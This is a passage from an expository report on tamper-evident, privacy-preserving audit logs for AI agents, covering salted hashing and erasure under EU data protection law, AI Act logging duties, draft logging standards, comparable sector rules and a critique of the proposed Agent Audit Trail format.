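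The gateway also records a reason for each decision, such as `path_denied:/etc/passwd`. If it had blocked an attempt to open Weiss's file, the reason could have included her name. Kodathala doesn't list these reasons among the encrypted data, so a redaction might leave her name in the log.

A firm could misuse redaction to remove embarrassing evidence. The entry in the chain shows that a redaction happened and roughly when, but doesn't prevent this misuse. If the firm logged its retention rule in advance, an auditor can check whether the email was old enough to redact. Under a one-year rule, the firm would need to explain why it redacted an email a week after a complaint.

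### Three keys out of a thousand

An audit also raises a problem of confidentiality, because the auditor may need Weiss's records but has no reason to see other clients' files. Bindschaedler and colleagues want an auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand to receive the keys to those three and no others. Their recorder derives its keys in two steps with HKDF, a standard function that computes new keys from an existing one and that nobody can feasibly run backwards:

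Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, number of batch t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, identifier of event i)

With batches of 100 events, a thousand events have ten batch keys Kₜ and a thousand event keys kₜ,ᵢ. The firm needs to store only the master secret, from which it can recompute the other keys. It gives the auditor three event keys, and the auditor can't derive a batch key or any other event's key from them. The auditor can still confirm that the other 997 records are unchanged, because the chain and the trees don't depend on the payloads.

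But anyone who obtains Kₜ can compute the keys to all 100 events in that batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a court could order the firm to hand over Kₜ, so the scheme limits what an auditor sees only if the firm can choose which keys to disclose.

The same feature undermines erasure. If the firm deletes the key to Weiss's event but keeps Kₜ, it can recompute the deleted key in microseconds and still decrypt the payload. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the firm must destroy or replace the batch's key material. But the firm can also recompute Kₜ from the master secret and the batch number, so destroying Kₜ doesn't erase the payload while the master secret exists. To erase one payload, the firm would have to use a new master secret to re-encrypt every payload it wants to keep, then destroy the old master secret.

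It is simpler to give each event its own random key. A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 megabytes, and destroying one key erases one payload. The auditor can still receive three keys out of a thousand. A firm could also use one random key per client, so that destroying a single key erases everything about Weiss. That gets awkward when one payload concerns several people, such as a spreadsheet of forty clients, because the harness would have to split it before encrypting it.

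### Why a hash can reveal a phone number

The hash that stays in the log can reveal the payload if the payload has few possible values. Suppose the agent looked up Weiss's phone number and the payload of that event is just the number. There are at most 10¹⁰ ten-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes per second, so someone with a copy of the log can hash every possible number in a few seconds and see which one matches. Destroying the encryption key doesn't help, because this attack doesn't use the ciphertext.

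The employee's answer in e₄ is even easier to guess. If its payload is either "approved" or "refused", an attacker can find out which by computing two hashes. A long payload is also at risk if the attacker knows most of it, as with a standard letter in which only the amount varies. A competitor who already has Weiss's file can hash it and learn whether the firm's agent handled it.

The remedy is to add a secret random value s, called a *salt*, before hashing:

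d = H(s ∥ m)

If s is 32 random bytes, an attacker has to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ values as well as the phone number, which is infeasible. The salt has to be secret, unlike the password salts that websites usually store next to the hashes, because an attacker who knew it could include it in each guess. Every payload needs its own salt. With a shared one, two records of the same phone number would have the same hash, and an auditor who received the salt for one payload could test guesses about all the others. The harness can encrypt the salt together with the payload, so destroying the key makes both unreadable.

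The EDPB considers hashes without a salt or secret key generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain. In aiAuthZ, users' signatures cover a plain SHA-256 hash of each message. The gateway also issues QR-code receipts that contain a hash of the message, which Kodathala designed to survive forwarding and screenshots. If the receipts use the same plain hash, anyone who was sent one could still test guesses about a short message after the gateway had redacted it.

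A salted hash is one kind of *commitment*, a value that fixes a message without revealing it. The EDPB mentions a stronger kind, called *perfectly hiding*. One such scheme computes C = gᵐqʳ, where m is the message, g and q are fixed public values and r is random. For any other message m′, some r′ gives the same C, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't tell which message the firm committed to. But anyone who could find r′ could pass off m′ as the original. This isn't feasible today, but a large quantum computer could do it. A salted hash withstands quantum computers much better, so it is the safer choice for a log that has to expose tampering for many years.

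### Whether the remains are still personal data

After the erasure, the firm still has the salted hash and possibly some unreadable ciphertext. Under the GDPR, personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If the hash or ciphertext counts as personal data, the firm hasn't finished erasing.

Under the EDPB's blockchain guidelines, encrypted personal data is still personal data, and destroying the key makes it unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption or finds a leaked copy. A hash of personal data also counts as personal data, though it should no longer be linkable to a person once the salt is deleted. The EDPB accepts that an entry which "would have lost all its semantics" can stay in a chain so that people can verify the other entries. Weiss's record after erasure fits that description quite well.

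The advice isn't entirely consistent. Where personal data must go on a chain, the EDPB prefers forms such as commitments and keyed hashes, but it later advises against recording hashed data there. Respondents to its public consultation asked it to recognise specific cryptographic methods as fully compliant, but the EDPB (2026) reports that it declined.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a more flexible view of who can identify a person. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had given the consultancy Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. According to the supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which brought the appeal, each comment carried a code associated with its author's identity. The Court held that such data is not personal "in all cases and for every person" (quoted by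 the law firm A&O Shearman in *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*). If a recipient has no realistic means of identifying the authors, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. The comments were still personal data for the agency, which therefore had to tell the authors who would receive them.

In July 2026 the EDPB applied this ruling in a draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data is anonymous only if the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. A company that processes data on behalf of another party must treat the data as personal if it is personal for that party. If the law gives someone access to the additional information needed to identify a person, that access counts as a realistic means of identification. The EDPB warns that identification tends to become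 easier over time, so data can stop being anonymous.

For Weiss's data, the ruling and the draft suggest the following:

| Holder | What it has | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, before erasure | Payload, key, salt and hash | Personal data |
| A cloud company that stores the payload for the firm | Ciphertext | Personal data, because it is personal data for the firm |
| A timestamping service | One hash for the whole session | Not personal data |
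| A regulator that can demand the payload | A checkpoint | Possibly personal data until the firm erases the payload |
| The firm, after erasure | Salted hash and metadata | Anonymous, if the metadata doesn't identify her |

The last row matters most to the firm, and no court has settled it, though a pending case comes close. In 2021 the EDPB decided that "lossy hashed data" derived from the contact details of people who didn't use WhatsApp was personal data, as PPC Land reported in *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*. WhatsApp challenged the decision, but the General Court, a lower court, refused to hear the case. In February 2026 the CJEU (2026) ruled that the challenge was admissible and sent it back to the General Court, which had not yet examined the merits. The law may also change, since EU lawmakers have been discussing the definition of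 personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus package, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz.

A salted hash has a better claim to being anonymous than ciphertext. The ciphertext still contains Weiss's whole file, and anyone who finds a forgotten copy of the key can read it. The hash is only 32 bytes long, so it can't contain the file, and without the salt nobody can check a guess against it. A careful firm should therefore delete the ciphertext wherever it can, rather than rely on having destroyed the key.

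### Showing less of a record

If each event has its own key, the firm can choose which payloads an auditor sees, but it can't hide part of a payload. To check whether someone approved the November email, an auditor needs the recipient, the approval and the attachment's hash, but not Weiss's income. The harness can salt and hash each field separately and put all the hashes in the record. The firm then reveals only the fields the auditor needs, each with its salt, and the auditor checks them against the hashes. This form of *selective disclosure* needs only ordinary hashing, but it takes more space, and the record shows how many fields there are.

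A *zero-knowledge proof* reveals even less, because it lets the firm prove to the auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without showing the data. For example, the firm could prove that the address in the email matches the address in the approval without revealing either. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, using such proofs to show that an event complied with a policy without revealing its payload. They hope that this would also protect payloads when a court compels disclosure. That seems doubtful while the firm still has the keys, because a court could order it to hand them over.

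Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computation than hashing, and someone has to translate the policy into an exact mathematical statement first. They suit rules such as "the two addresses must match" better than questions about whether a message was misleading. The EDPB's blockchain guidelines list them as a way to reduce risks, but only after careful testing and together with other safeguards. Separately hashed fields are enough for most audits. A proof is more useful when the auditor has to check thousands of records and shouldn't see any of them. The firm has to create the proof before it erases the payload, but it can keep the proof afterward.

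### What the audit loses

Once the firm has erased the payloads, the log can answer only some of the questions about the November email.

| Question | After erasure |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the records since November? | The chain and an outside checkpoint still show this |
| Which tools did the agent use, and when? | The metadata still shows this |
| Who received the file? | Unknown |
| Did an employee approve sending it? | Known only if the decision is in the metadata, and then without the file or address it covered |
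| Is a file that turns up later the one the agent sent? | Nobody can check without the salt |

The drawback in the last row comes directly from the salt. With a plain hash, Weiss could hash a copy of the file years later and show that it was the one in the record. The salt prevents strangers from testing guesses this way, but once it is gone, Weiss can't test her own copy either.

Erasure can also hurt an honest firm. If an employee did approve the email, erasing the record destroys the firm's best proof of that. The firm could check the email against its policy before erasing it and log the result, but a later auditor would have to take that result on trust. The auditor also can't tell from an unreadable payload whether the firm erased it lawfully or lost it.

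Before the firm destroys the keys, it can give Weiss a copy of the payloads about her, with their salts and the matching records. It must first remove other people's data, and she can verify what remains only if the harness hashed each field separately. She can later use the copy to prove what the log contained, even though the firm no longer can.

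## What laws and official standards require

The firm in the November case has so far chosen its own safeguards, except that it had to erase Clara Weiss's data. The main law that requires AI systems to keep logs is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, but it requires this only of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and safety components in products such as lifts. An agent that searches and emails a firm's files isn't high-risk in itself, but it could become high-risk if the firm used it to sort job applications.

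### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act

Article 12, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. To that end, the system must be able to record events relevant for three things:

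- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- monitoring by the *provider*, the company that develops or markets the system, after the system is on the market;
- monitoring by the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

The Act lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. These logs must include at least:

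- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

An auditor could find out from these fields who checked a match but not what they decided. The list also leaves out searches without a match, so the minimum log can't show how often the system missed someone who was in the database.

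Article 12 covers what a system can record, while Articles 19 and 26(6) cover how long companies must keep the records. Article 19, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period.

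The vendor probably controls the logs if it hosts the agent, and the firm does if it runs the agent on its own servers. Copies kept by a separate model provider may fall under neither duty. If these rules had applied to the email of 3 November 2026, the firm could have deleted the record in early May 2027, unless the agent's purpose called for keeping it longer.

### Application dates and exceptions

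These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in July an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. One reason the amendment gives for the delay is that technical standards were late. It leaves the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) unchanged.

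It also limits which systems the duties will cover. A recruitment system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I to which Article 12 doesn't directly apply. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where the law on those products already gives equivalent protection.

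### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 doesn't prescribe a format, and the provider chooses which fields to log, except for biometric identification. Article 13 comes closest to requiring self-description. It requires a system's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs. But this explanation can be in a separate manual, and nothing links a record to the version of the manual in force when the system wrote it. A firm could therefore redefine an approval code later without changing any records.

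The July amendment lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request information and documentation in a "machine-readable format" from the authorities that supervise AI products. This probably includes logs, although the text doesn't mention them. The provision doesn't cover how a system should write its records.

The EU AI Act doesn't require tamper evidence, such as checkpoints that would help others detect a rewritten log. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but this doesn't cover changes made by the firm that keeps the log. A firm caught rewriting its log could still be penalised. Rewriting probably breaches the duty to keep the log, since an altered record is no longer the one the system generated. A company that gives authorities incorrect information also risks a fine of up to €7.5 million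 or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's logging duties cover only the logs that the system itself generates. An auditor also needs a record from a mail gateway or another party to establish that those logs are complete, but the Act doesn't require one.

### How the two logging standards fit together

Two technical standards are meant to supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, comes from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that the Commission asked to write standards for the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as the technical foundation and the European one as connecting it to the law.

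A provider that follows a European standard accepted by the Commission gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law and then has its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method has to show that its method works.

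CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) makes the international standard a normative reference, so the parts it cites become requirements for anyone who claims to follow the European standard. It also has an annex that relates its clauses to the AI Act.

### From a common format to an example

BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for a European logging standard, was more ambitious than either current draft. Written while the AI Act was still a draft, it proposed to define both the syntax and the meaning of log formats, "including machine-readable schemas". It also suggested publishing the schema with an open-source software library, partly to make compliance cheaper for small companies. The Commission's observers told the proposer that authorities might not need real-time transmission, and that a "blackbox" from which they could retrieve data when needed might be enough.

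The international standard doesn't set a common log format. In October 2024, the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), approved a scope covering requirements for logging and "guidance on a supporting information model". An *information model* describes the kinds of data in a log and how they relate to each other. In the draft that went to a vote a year later, the model is in an informative annex, so companies can follow the standard without using it. The German engineering association VDE confirms in its publication *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft doesn't impose a fixed schema and that the annex contains a sample data structure that companies can adapt.

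The standard needs this flexibility because it has to cover a lift, a credit-scoring program and an email agent, whose logs have few fields in common. But the flexibility also lets two vendors follow the standard and still produce logs that an auditor can't read with the same program.

### What the drafts require of a record

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The public part of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) rarely uses "shall" for the log properties that matter most to an auditor.

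| Subject | Wording of the 2025 draft | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable logs | Logs can be machine-readable, for example in JSON | Possibility |
| Checks for tampering | Logging can include them | Possibility |
| Integrity over time | Entries should be recorded in a way that ensures it | Recommendation |
| Time format | Timestamps should follow the ISO standard for dates and times | Recommendation |
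| Protection of the log | The organisation shall identify its requirements for integrity and confidentiality | Requirement, but with no stated method |
| Log structure | The technical documentation shall, as applicable, specify the data structures used | Requirement |
| Full storage and other failures | The documentation shall, as applicable, specify how the system handles them | Requirement |

The requirement to document data structures is the most useful, because it makes a firm record what a 2 in its approval field means. The draft is much less strict about the entries themselves and allows free-form ones, such as screenshots. According to VDE's summary, logs must also record error details and the steps taken to handle errors, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. A log could contain all of this and still omit the recipient of an email.

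The draft lets providers choose which events to log based on their assessment of risk. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is true, but if they add a field later, the earlier logs will still lack that information. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which would shorten such gaps but not fill them.

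The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning for a provider or competent authority to check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A client who wants to know whether an employee approved one email could not find out from these checks, because the document agent could send the file without approval while running the right version and doing the kind of work it was sold for.

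The European draft's definition of *event* could also help that client, because it includes an expected change that doesn't occur. If the harness should have asked for approval and didn't, the missing request is an event that the log could record. However, the draft defines *integrity* as "accuracy and completeness", which combines two properties that an auditor has to test separately.

The draft also ties some duties to the kind of harm a system could cause. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. That could take much longer than six months, and it is a better rule for harms that take years to appear, such as those caused by a wrongly calibrated medical device.

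### Neither standard is finished

ISO/IEC 24970 does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Smith reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication. In mid-November, the German standards body DIN still listed it as a project on its *Artificial intelligence* page and offered only the December 2025 draft for sale. The planned title includes the year 2026, so publication may be close.

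The European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, is further behind. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures the two bodies adopted to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. But prEN 18229-1 only opened for comment on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry now gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. The Commission would then have about six months to review it before the duties for Annex III systems begin. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had been published by then, and it covers quality management.

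DIN also charges for the full drafts, at least €105.20 for the 2025 draft of the international standard and €90.50 for the 2026 draft of the European one. The free preview of the international draft leaves out its information model and its clauses on required information, storage and access. The preview of the European draft leaves out the clause on log protection, so readers can't tell from the preview whether the draft requires tamper evidence. VDE's summary of the international draft mentions secure backups and rules on who may read, write or delete logs, but not hash chains or outside checkpoints.

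The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made. That would help outsiders follow the drafting, but a client or small vendor might still have to buy the standards to learn what an adequate log contains.

### Brokers, drug makers and automated cars

Older rules in other fields say more about the record itself.

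Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep the business messages they send, and any approvals of those messages, for at least three years. Since an amendment adopted in 2022, broker-dealers that keep records electronically can use either write-once storage or a time-stamped audit trail. The audit trail must record every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable, with enough detail to recreate the original. The recordkeeping system must automatically verify that its storage processes are complete and accurate, and it must be able to produce copies that people can read and copies in a commonly used electronic format.

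In drug regulation, the US rules in 21 CFR Part 11 apply to electronic records that companies keep for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They require secure, computer-generated audit trails with the time of each entry, change or deletion, and a change must not hide the earlier content. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can move the signature to another record by ordinary means. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would not strictly enforce some of these requirements, including the one on audit trails, but other rules on drug records still apply.

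UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in their lane without the driver steering. Each car must have a data storage system that records a fixed list of events, such as the automated system switching on, asking the driver to take over, being overridden by the driver or beginning an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry must include the event's type, date and time, and its reason where relevant. The software version must also be identifiable. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity, be protected against manipulation and be readable through a standard interface.

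| | AI Act | SEC Rule 17a-4 | 21 CFR Part 11 | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Events relevant to three purposes; fixed fields only for remote biometric identification | Listed types of business record | Records that other FDA rules require | Listed driving occurrences |
| Protection against changes | No method or standard stated | Write-once storage, or an audit trail that can recreate the original | An audit trail that keeps earlier entries visible | Protection against manipulation |
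| Reading the record | Instructions on interpreting logs, where relevant | Human-readable and common electronic formats | Human-readable and electronic copies | A standard electronic interface |
| Retention | At least six months | Usually three or six years | As long as the underlying record | Depends on national law |

If the firm in the November case were a broker-dealer, it would have to keep the email together with its approval. If someone changed "refused" to "approved", the firm would have to keep both versions and the time of the change. This goes further than tamper evidence, because it preserves the original. Under a rule like Part 11, the approval would also need the approver's name and a link to the particular file.

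Regulation 157 lists the fields a log must contain, but the AI Act doesn't because its scope is too broad. Regulation 157 covers one type of car, so it was predictable that investigators would ask who was driving. Nobody can make such a list for every high-risk system. But the Act's breadth doesn't explain why it lacks protection against changes to logs, because a hash chain or an audit trail works the same way for a credit score and a lift. A rule requiring that protection wouldn't have to prescribe a technology. The SEC's audit-trail option sets out what the system must achieve and lets each firm decide how.

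None of these older rules requires a checkpoint outside the company, so they protect better against a dishonest employee than against a dishonest firm. The SEC partly compensates by requiring a senior officer or an outside party to commit to giving regulators access to the records if the firm doesn't. However, access alone doesn't show whether the firm wrote the records truthfully.

### Incident reports in California and New York

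Two US states have passed laws regulating the developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires operational logs. An incident report under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could write all of this from memory. SB 53 also requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but those documents describe plans and assessments, not individual actions. The version of the RAISE Act that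 New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep test results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, but that requirement did not cover what deployed systems did.

The incidents these laws cover, such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, are also far more serious than a misdirected email. An investigator would need detailed records even more than the client does, but would depend on what the developer had chosen to keep.

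### Whether an Article 12 log is enough for an audit

A provider could reasonably argue that a log which satisfies Article 12 is enough. The article's three purposes are broad, and "risk" covers fundamental rights as well as safety. Authorities don't have to rely on the logs alone, because they can also demand technical documentation. The July amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to retain data it needs to assess their compliance. All this may well be enough for an authority that wants to know whether a system still behaves like the one its provider assessed.

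It is less convincing for a question about one decision. Suppose the firm uses its agent to reject job applications, which is a high-risk use, and promises that a person reviews every rejection. The log records each application, its score, the version of the system and any errors, which arguably serves all three purposes. If a rejected applicant asks whether anyone reviewed her case, those records don't contain the answer.

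The log may not show whether a person reviewed a recruitment decision. Article 12 requires logs to include the names of human reviewers for remote biometric identification but not for recruitment. The international draft includes human oversight as a trigger for logging, so a firm that follows it might record when a reviewer overturns a rejection. But a reviewer who agrees with the system may leave no record, and without a field for the review, an auditor can't distinguish that case from one that nobody reviewed.

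Even if the log contains the reviewer's name, the firm could have added it after the complaint. The firm could also have left rejected applications out of the log, and only a separate record, such as the recruitment website's list of submissions, would reveal that. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes more generally that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a given claim.

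The applicant also has no right to the log under the AI Act. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but the deployer writes that explanation. She would have to persuade an authority to investigate, or use data protection law to request the data about her.

Engineering advice for providers reflects the same limits. The aai-institute's *Record keeping* guide maps Article 12's purposes to ordinary observability tools, such as logs of each model output, checks for data drift and version numbers for datasets. None of these tools prevents a firm from revising its records.

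Article 12 sets a minimum, which providers may exceed. A company that buys a recruitment system can add the missing requirements to the contract: a named reviewer for each rejection, a daily checkpoint sent to the buyer and regular comparison with the website's list. Applicants would still need protection from the buyer, which could, for example, also send the checkpoints to an outside auditor.

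## Existing formats compared

A company that buys an AI system could shorten its contract by naming a log format instead of listing every requirement. Older formats for ordinary computer logs cover part of what an auditor needs, and several people proposed formats for AI agents in 2026. An auditor investigating the email of 3 November would want to know the following about any of them:

- which fields it requires;
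- how its records explain their own structure and meaning;
- how it exposes later changes;
- whether anyone other than the audited firm writes records;
- how it handles a request for erasure, such as Clara Weiss's;
- whether it is a published standard, a working group's draft or an individual proposal.

### What an Internet-Draft is

Most of the AI-specific formats are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents on the IETF's website. Anyone may submit one, and the IETF publishes it without evaluating or endorsing the idea. Each version expires after at most six months and carries a standard notice that drafts should be cited only as "work in progress".

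*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is labeled "Standards Track", but on a draft that label shows only what the author hopes the document will become. The IETF's document database listed the first version as an individual draft that no part of the IETF had taken up.

A draft gains standing when an IETF working group adopts it. The group then controls the text and may change any of it. If the group and the IETF's leadership approve the draft, it becomes an RFC, though not every RFC is a standard.

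### Syslog, PROV and OCSF

Many servers and network devices send their logs as syslog messages. RFC 5424, a Proposed Standard from 2009, gives each message a header with its priority, time, host, application and type, followed by optional labelled values and free text. The sender can leave most of the header blank, and the standard has no fields for approvals or recipients.

RFC 5848 adds signatures to syslog. The sending machine periodically sends an extra message with hashes of its recent messages and a signature over those hashes, so a receiver can detect edited, missing and reordered messages. However, the machine signs its own messages, so a dishonest firm can sign false ones. RFC 5848 also defines only one signature scheme, DSA, which NIST's 2023 signature standard no longer allows for new signatures.

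PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a standard for describing where things came from. It has three basic categories, which are entities, activities and agents, and an agent can be a person, an organisation or a program. A PROV record could state that sending the email used the file, and that the document agent acted on behalf of the employee. Every term has a web identifier, so the records are largely self-describing. But PROV doesn't require a firm to record any of this, and it has no method for detecting changes to the records.

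The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which Amazon Web Services, Splunk and other companies started in 2022, defines classes of events for security logs. Every event must include a time, a class, an activity, a severity and the schema version. The email class has fields for the sender and recipients, so an OCSF record could show an auditor where an emailed file went. It would not normally show whether an employee had approved the message. OCSF also relies on the system that stores the events to protect them from tampering.

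### Agent Audit Trail

Sharif, who works at the company CyberSecAI, revised Agent Audit Trail on 19 August 2026. Each record is a JSON object with twelve mandatory fields. Seven types of action are available: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and lifecycle (such as the start of a session). In this format, the document agent's email could look like this, with the long identifiers and hashes shortened:

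```
{
  "record_id": "5e0c7a12-...",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-03T14:02:00.000Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:documents.firm.example",
  "agent_version": "3.4.1",
  "session_id": "c81f04d6-...",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "send_email",
    "parameters_hash": "d4b1...",
    "authorization_record_id": "07ae93f2-..."
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L1",
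  "record_phase": "post_execution",
  "parent_record_id": "07ae93f2-...",
  "prev_hash": "91c6..."
}
```

The trust level, from L0 to L4, describes how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity. The last field is the SHA-256 hash of the previous record, serialized in the canonical form of RFC 8785, so the records form a hash chain. With its full identifiers, this record would have every field that Sharif requires, but it would still lack a lot of the information an auditor needs.

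| The auditor's question | What the record offers |
|---|---|
| Who received the file? | A hash of the tool's arguments |
| Which file did the agent send? | The same hash |
| Who approved sending it? | A reference to an earlier record, which need not name a person |
| Did the mail server accept the message? | "success", according to the record's writer |
| Which model asked for the email? | Nothing, because the model's name is optional |
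| Who wrote the record? | The agent itself, which Sharif's rules assume if the record names no other writer |
| Which version of the format does the record follow? | Nothing |

The record omits the recipient because Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs, to protect privacy. The firm may keep them in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier, but doesn't have to. If it hasn't kept them, the auditor can't determine whether the email complied with the firm's rule.

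If the firm kept the arguments, the auditor can hash them and compare the result with the record. The hashes could differ even if the firm is honest, because Sharif doesn't specify how to turn the arguments into bytes before hashing. The hash also has no salt, so someone who knows the rest of the message could test guesses about the recipient.

### Where the approval goes

The format has no obvious place to record an employee's approval. An escalation record shows that the agent referred a question to a person but has no field for the answer. The optional `human_override` field is for cases where a person intervened in the agent's action or overrode it. A decision record describes a decision the agent made autonomously.

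In Sharif's example, a decision record authorises a payment of £500. The record has the type "approve", a confidence score of 0.97 and a reference to a payment policy, but it doesn't mention a person. In the email record above, `authorization_record_id` could likewise point to a record in which the agent approved its own request. A firm could add its own field for the approver, but an auditor's standard software couldn't interpret it.

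### Records written before the action

The August revision mainly adds `record_phase`, which shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif explains that in the first version, a log written entirely afterwards could pass as evidence that a policy check had stopped something. Software must now write the record of a denied or escalated decision before the action. The revision also requires systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act to write one record before they send a message, move money or change anything else outside themselves, and a second with the result.

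This is an improvement because, if the harness crashes while sending the email, the log still shows that it was about to send it. However, the program that writes the log also fills in this field, so it can enter "pre_execution" even if it writes the record an hour late. Sharif's own example labels a call to a sanctions-screening tool "pre_execution", but the same record gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known beforehand. An outside timestamp on the record would be better evidence if the mail server's log showed that the email left after that time. Sharif recommends such timestamps only at trust level L3 and above.

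The new field also gives "success" two meanings. In a record written after the action, it means that the action worked, but in one written before, it means only that the action was allowed to proceed. A program that counts successful emails without checking the phase could count the same email twice, or count one that was never sent.

### Who writes the trail

Agents at levels L0 and L1 may write their own records. From L2 upwards, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, sign the records with its own key. The records must then name that component. Sharif argues that this component "has no incentive to omit or alter records", which holds for a gateway run by another company but not for one the audited firm runs itself.

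Sharif also suggests keeping two copies of the log, one that engineers can search and one that is append-only, with a compliance team or an outside auditor in charge of the second. Comparing them every hour or day would expose a change to either copy. The advice is sensible, but it is in an appendix and isn't a requirement.

### Tombstones

To erase a record, the firm replaces it with a *tombstone*, which keeps the record's identifier, time and previous hash but not its content. If the firm erases e₅, the record of the email, the tombstone's hash will not match the hash of e₅ stored in the next record, e₆. The firm therefore also writes e₅'s original hash into the tombstone, and the auditor's software accepts the mismatch if that hash equals the one in e₆.

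Anyone who can edit the log can misuse tombstones. To remove e₄, the record of the employee's answer, they can replace it with a tombstone, copy the required hash from e₅ and give privacy law as the reason. The old chain doesn't cover the tombstone's date or reason, so either could be false. The aiAuthZ gateway handles redactions better by adding an entry about each one to the end of its chain, where the next checkpoint will cover it.

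Sharif's instructions for verifying a chain don't mention tombstones and require software to flag every mismatch as tampering, but the draft's section on tombstones requires it to accept some mismatches. Two programs that follow the draft could therefore disagree about whether the same lawful erasure is tampering. The tombstone also keeps any signature from the original record, but nobody can check that signature once the signed content is gone.

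The tombstone can retain an optional *content fingerprint*, a hash of everything in the action before redaction. Someone with an exact copy of the content could then show that it existed. Sharif writes that nobody can recover the data from the hash. However, the hash is unsalted, so an outsider could still recover short content by guessing.

### Other faults in the draft

The records include the agent's software version but not the format version. `record_phase` became mandatory in August, so a July record that followed the first version of the format would fail a check against the second, and the auditor could not determine why from the record alone. Sharif defines the fields in prose and doesn't supply a machine-readable schema, so every developer has to write one.

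Exporting records to syslog can truncate them, and a truncated record no longer matches its hash. RFC 5424 requires receivers to accept messages of up to 480 bytes and recommends that they accept up to 2,048, but they may truncate longer ones. Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes, and the syslog version also repeats some fields in its header.

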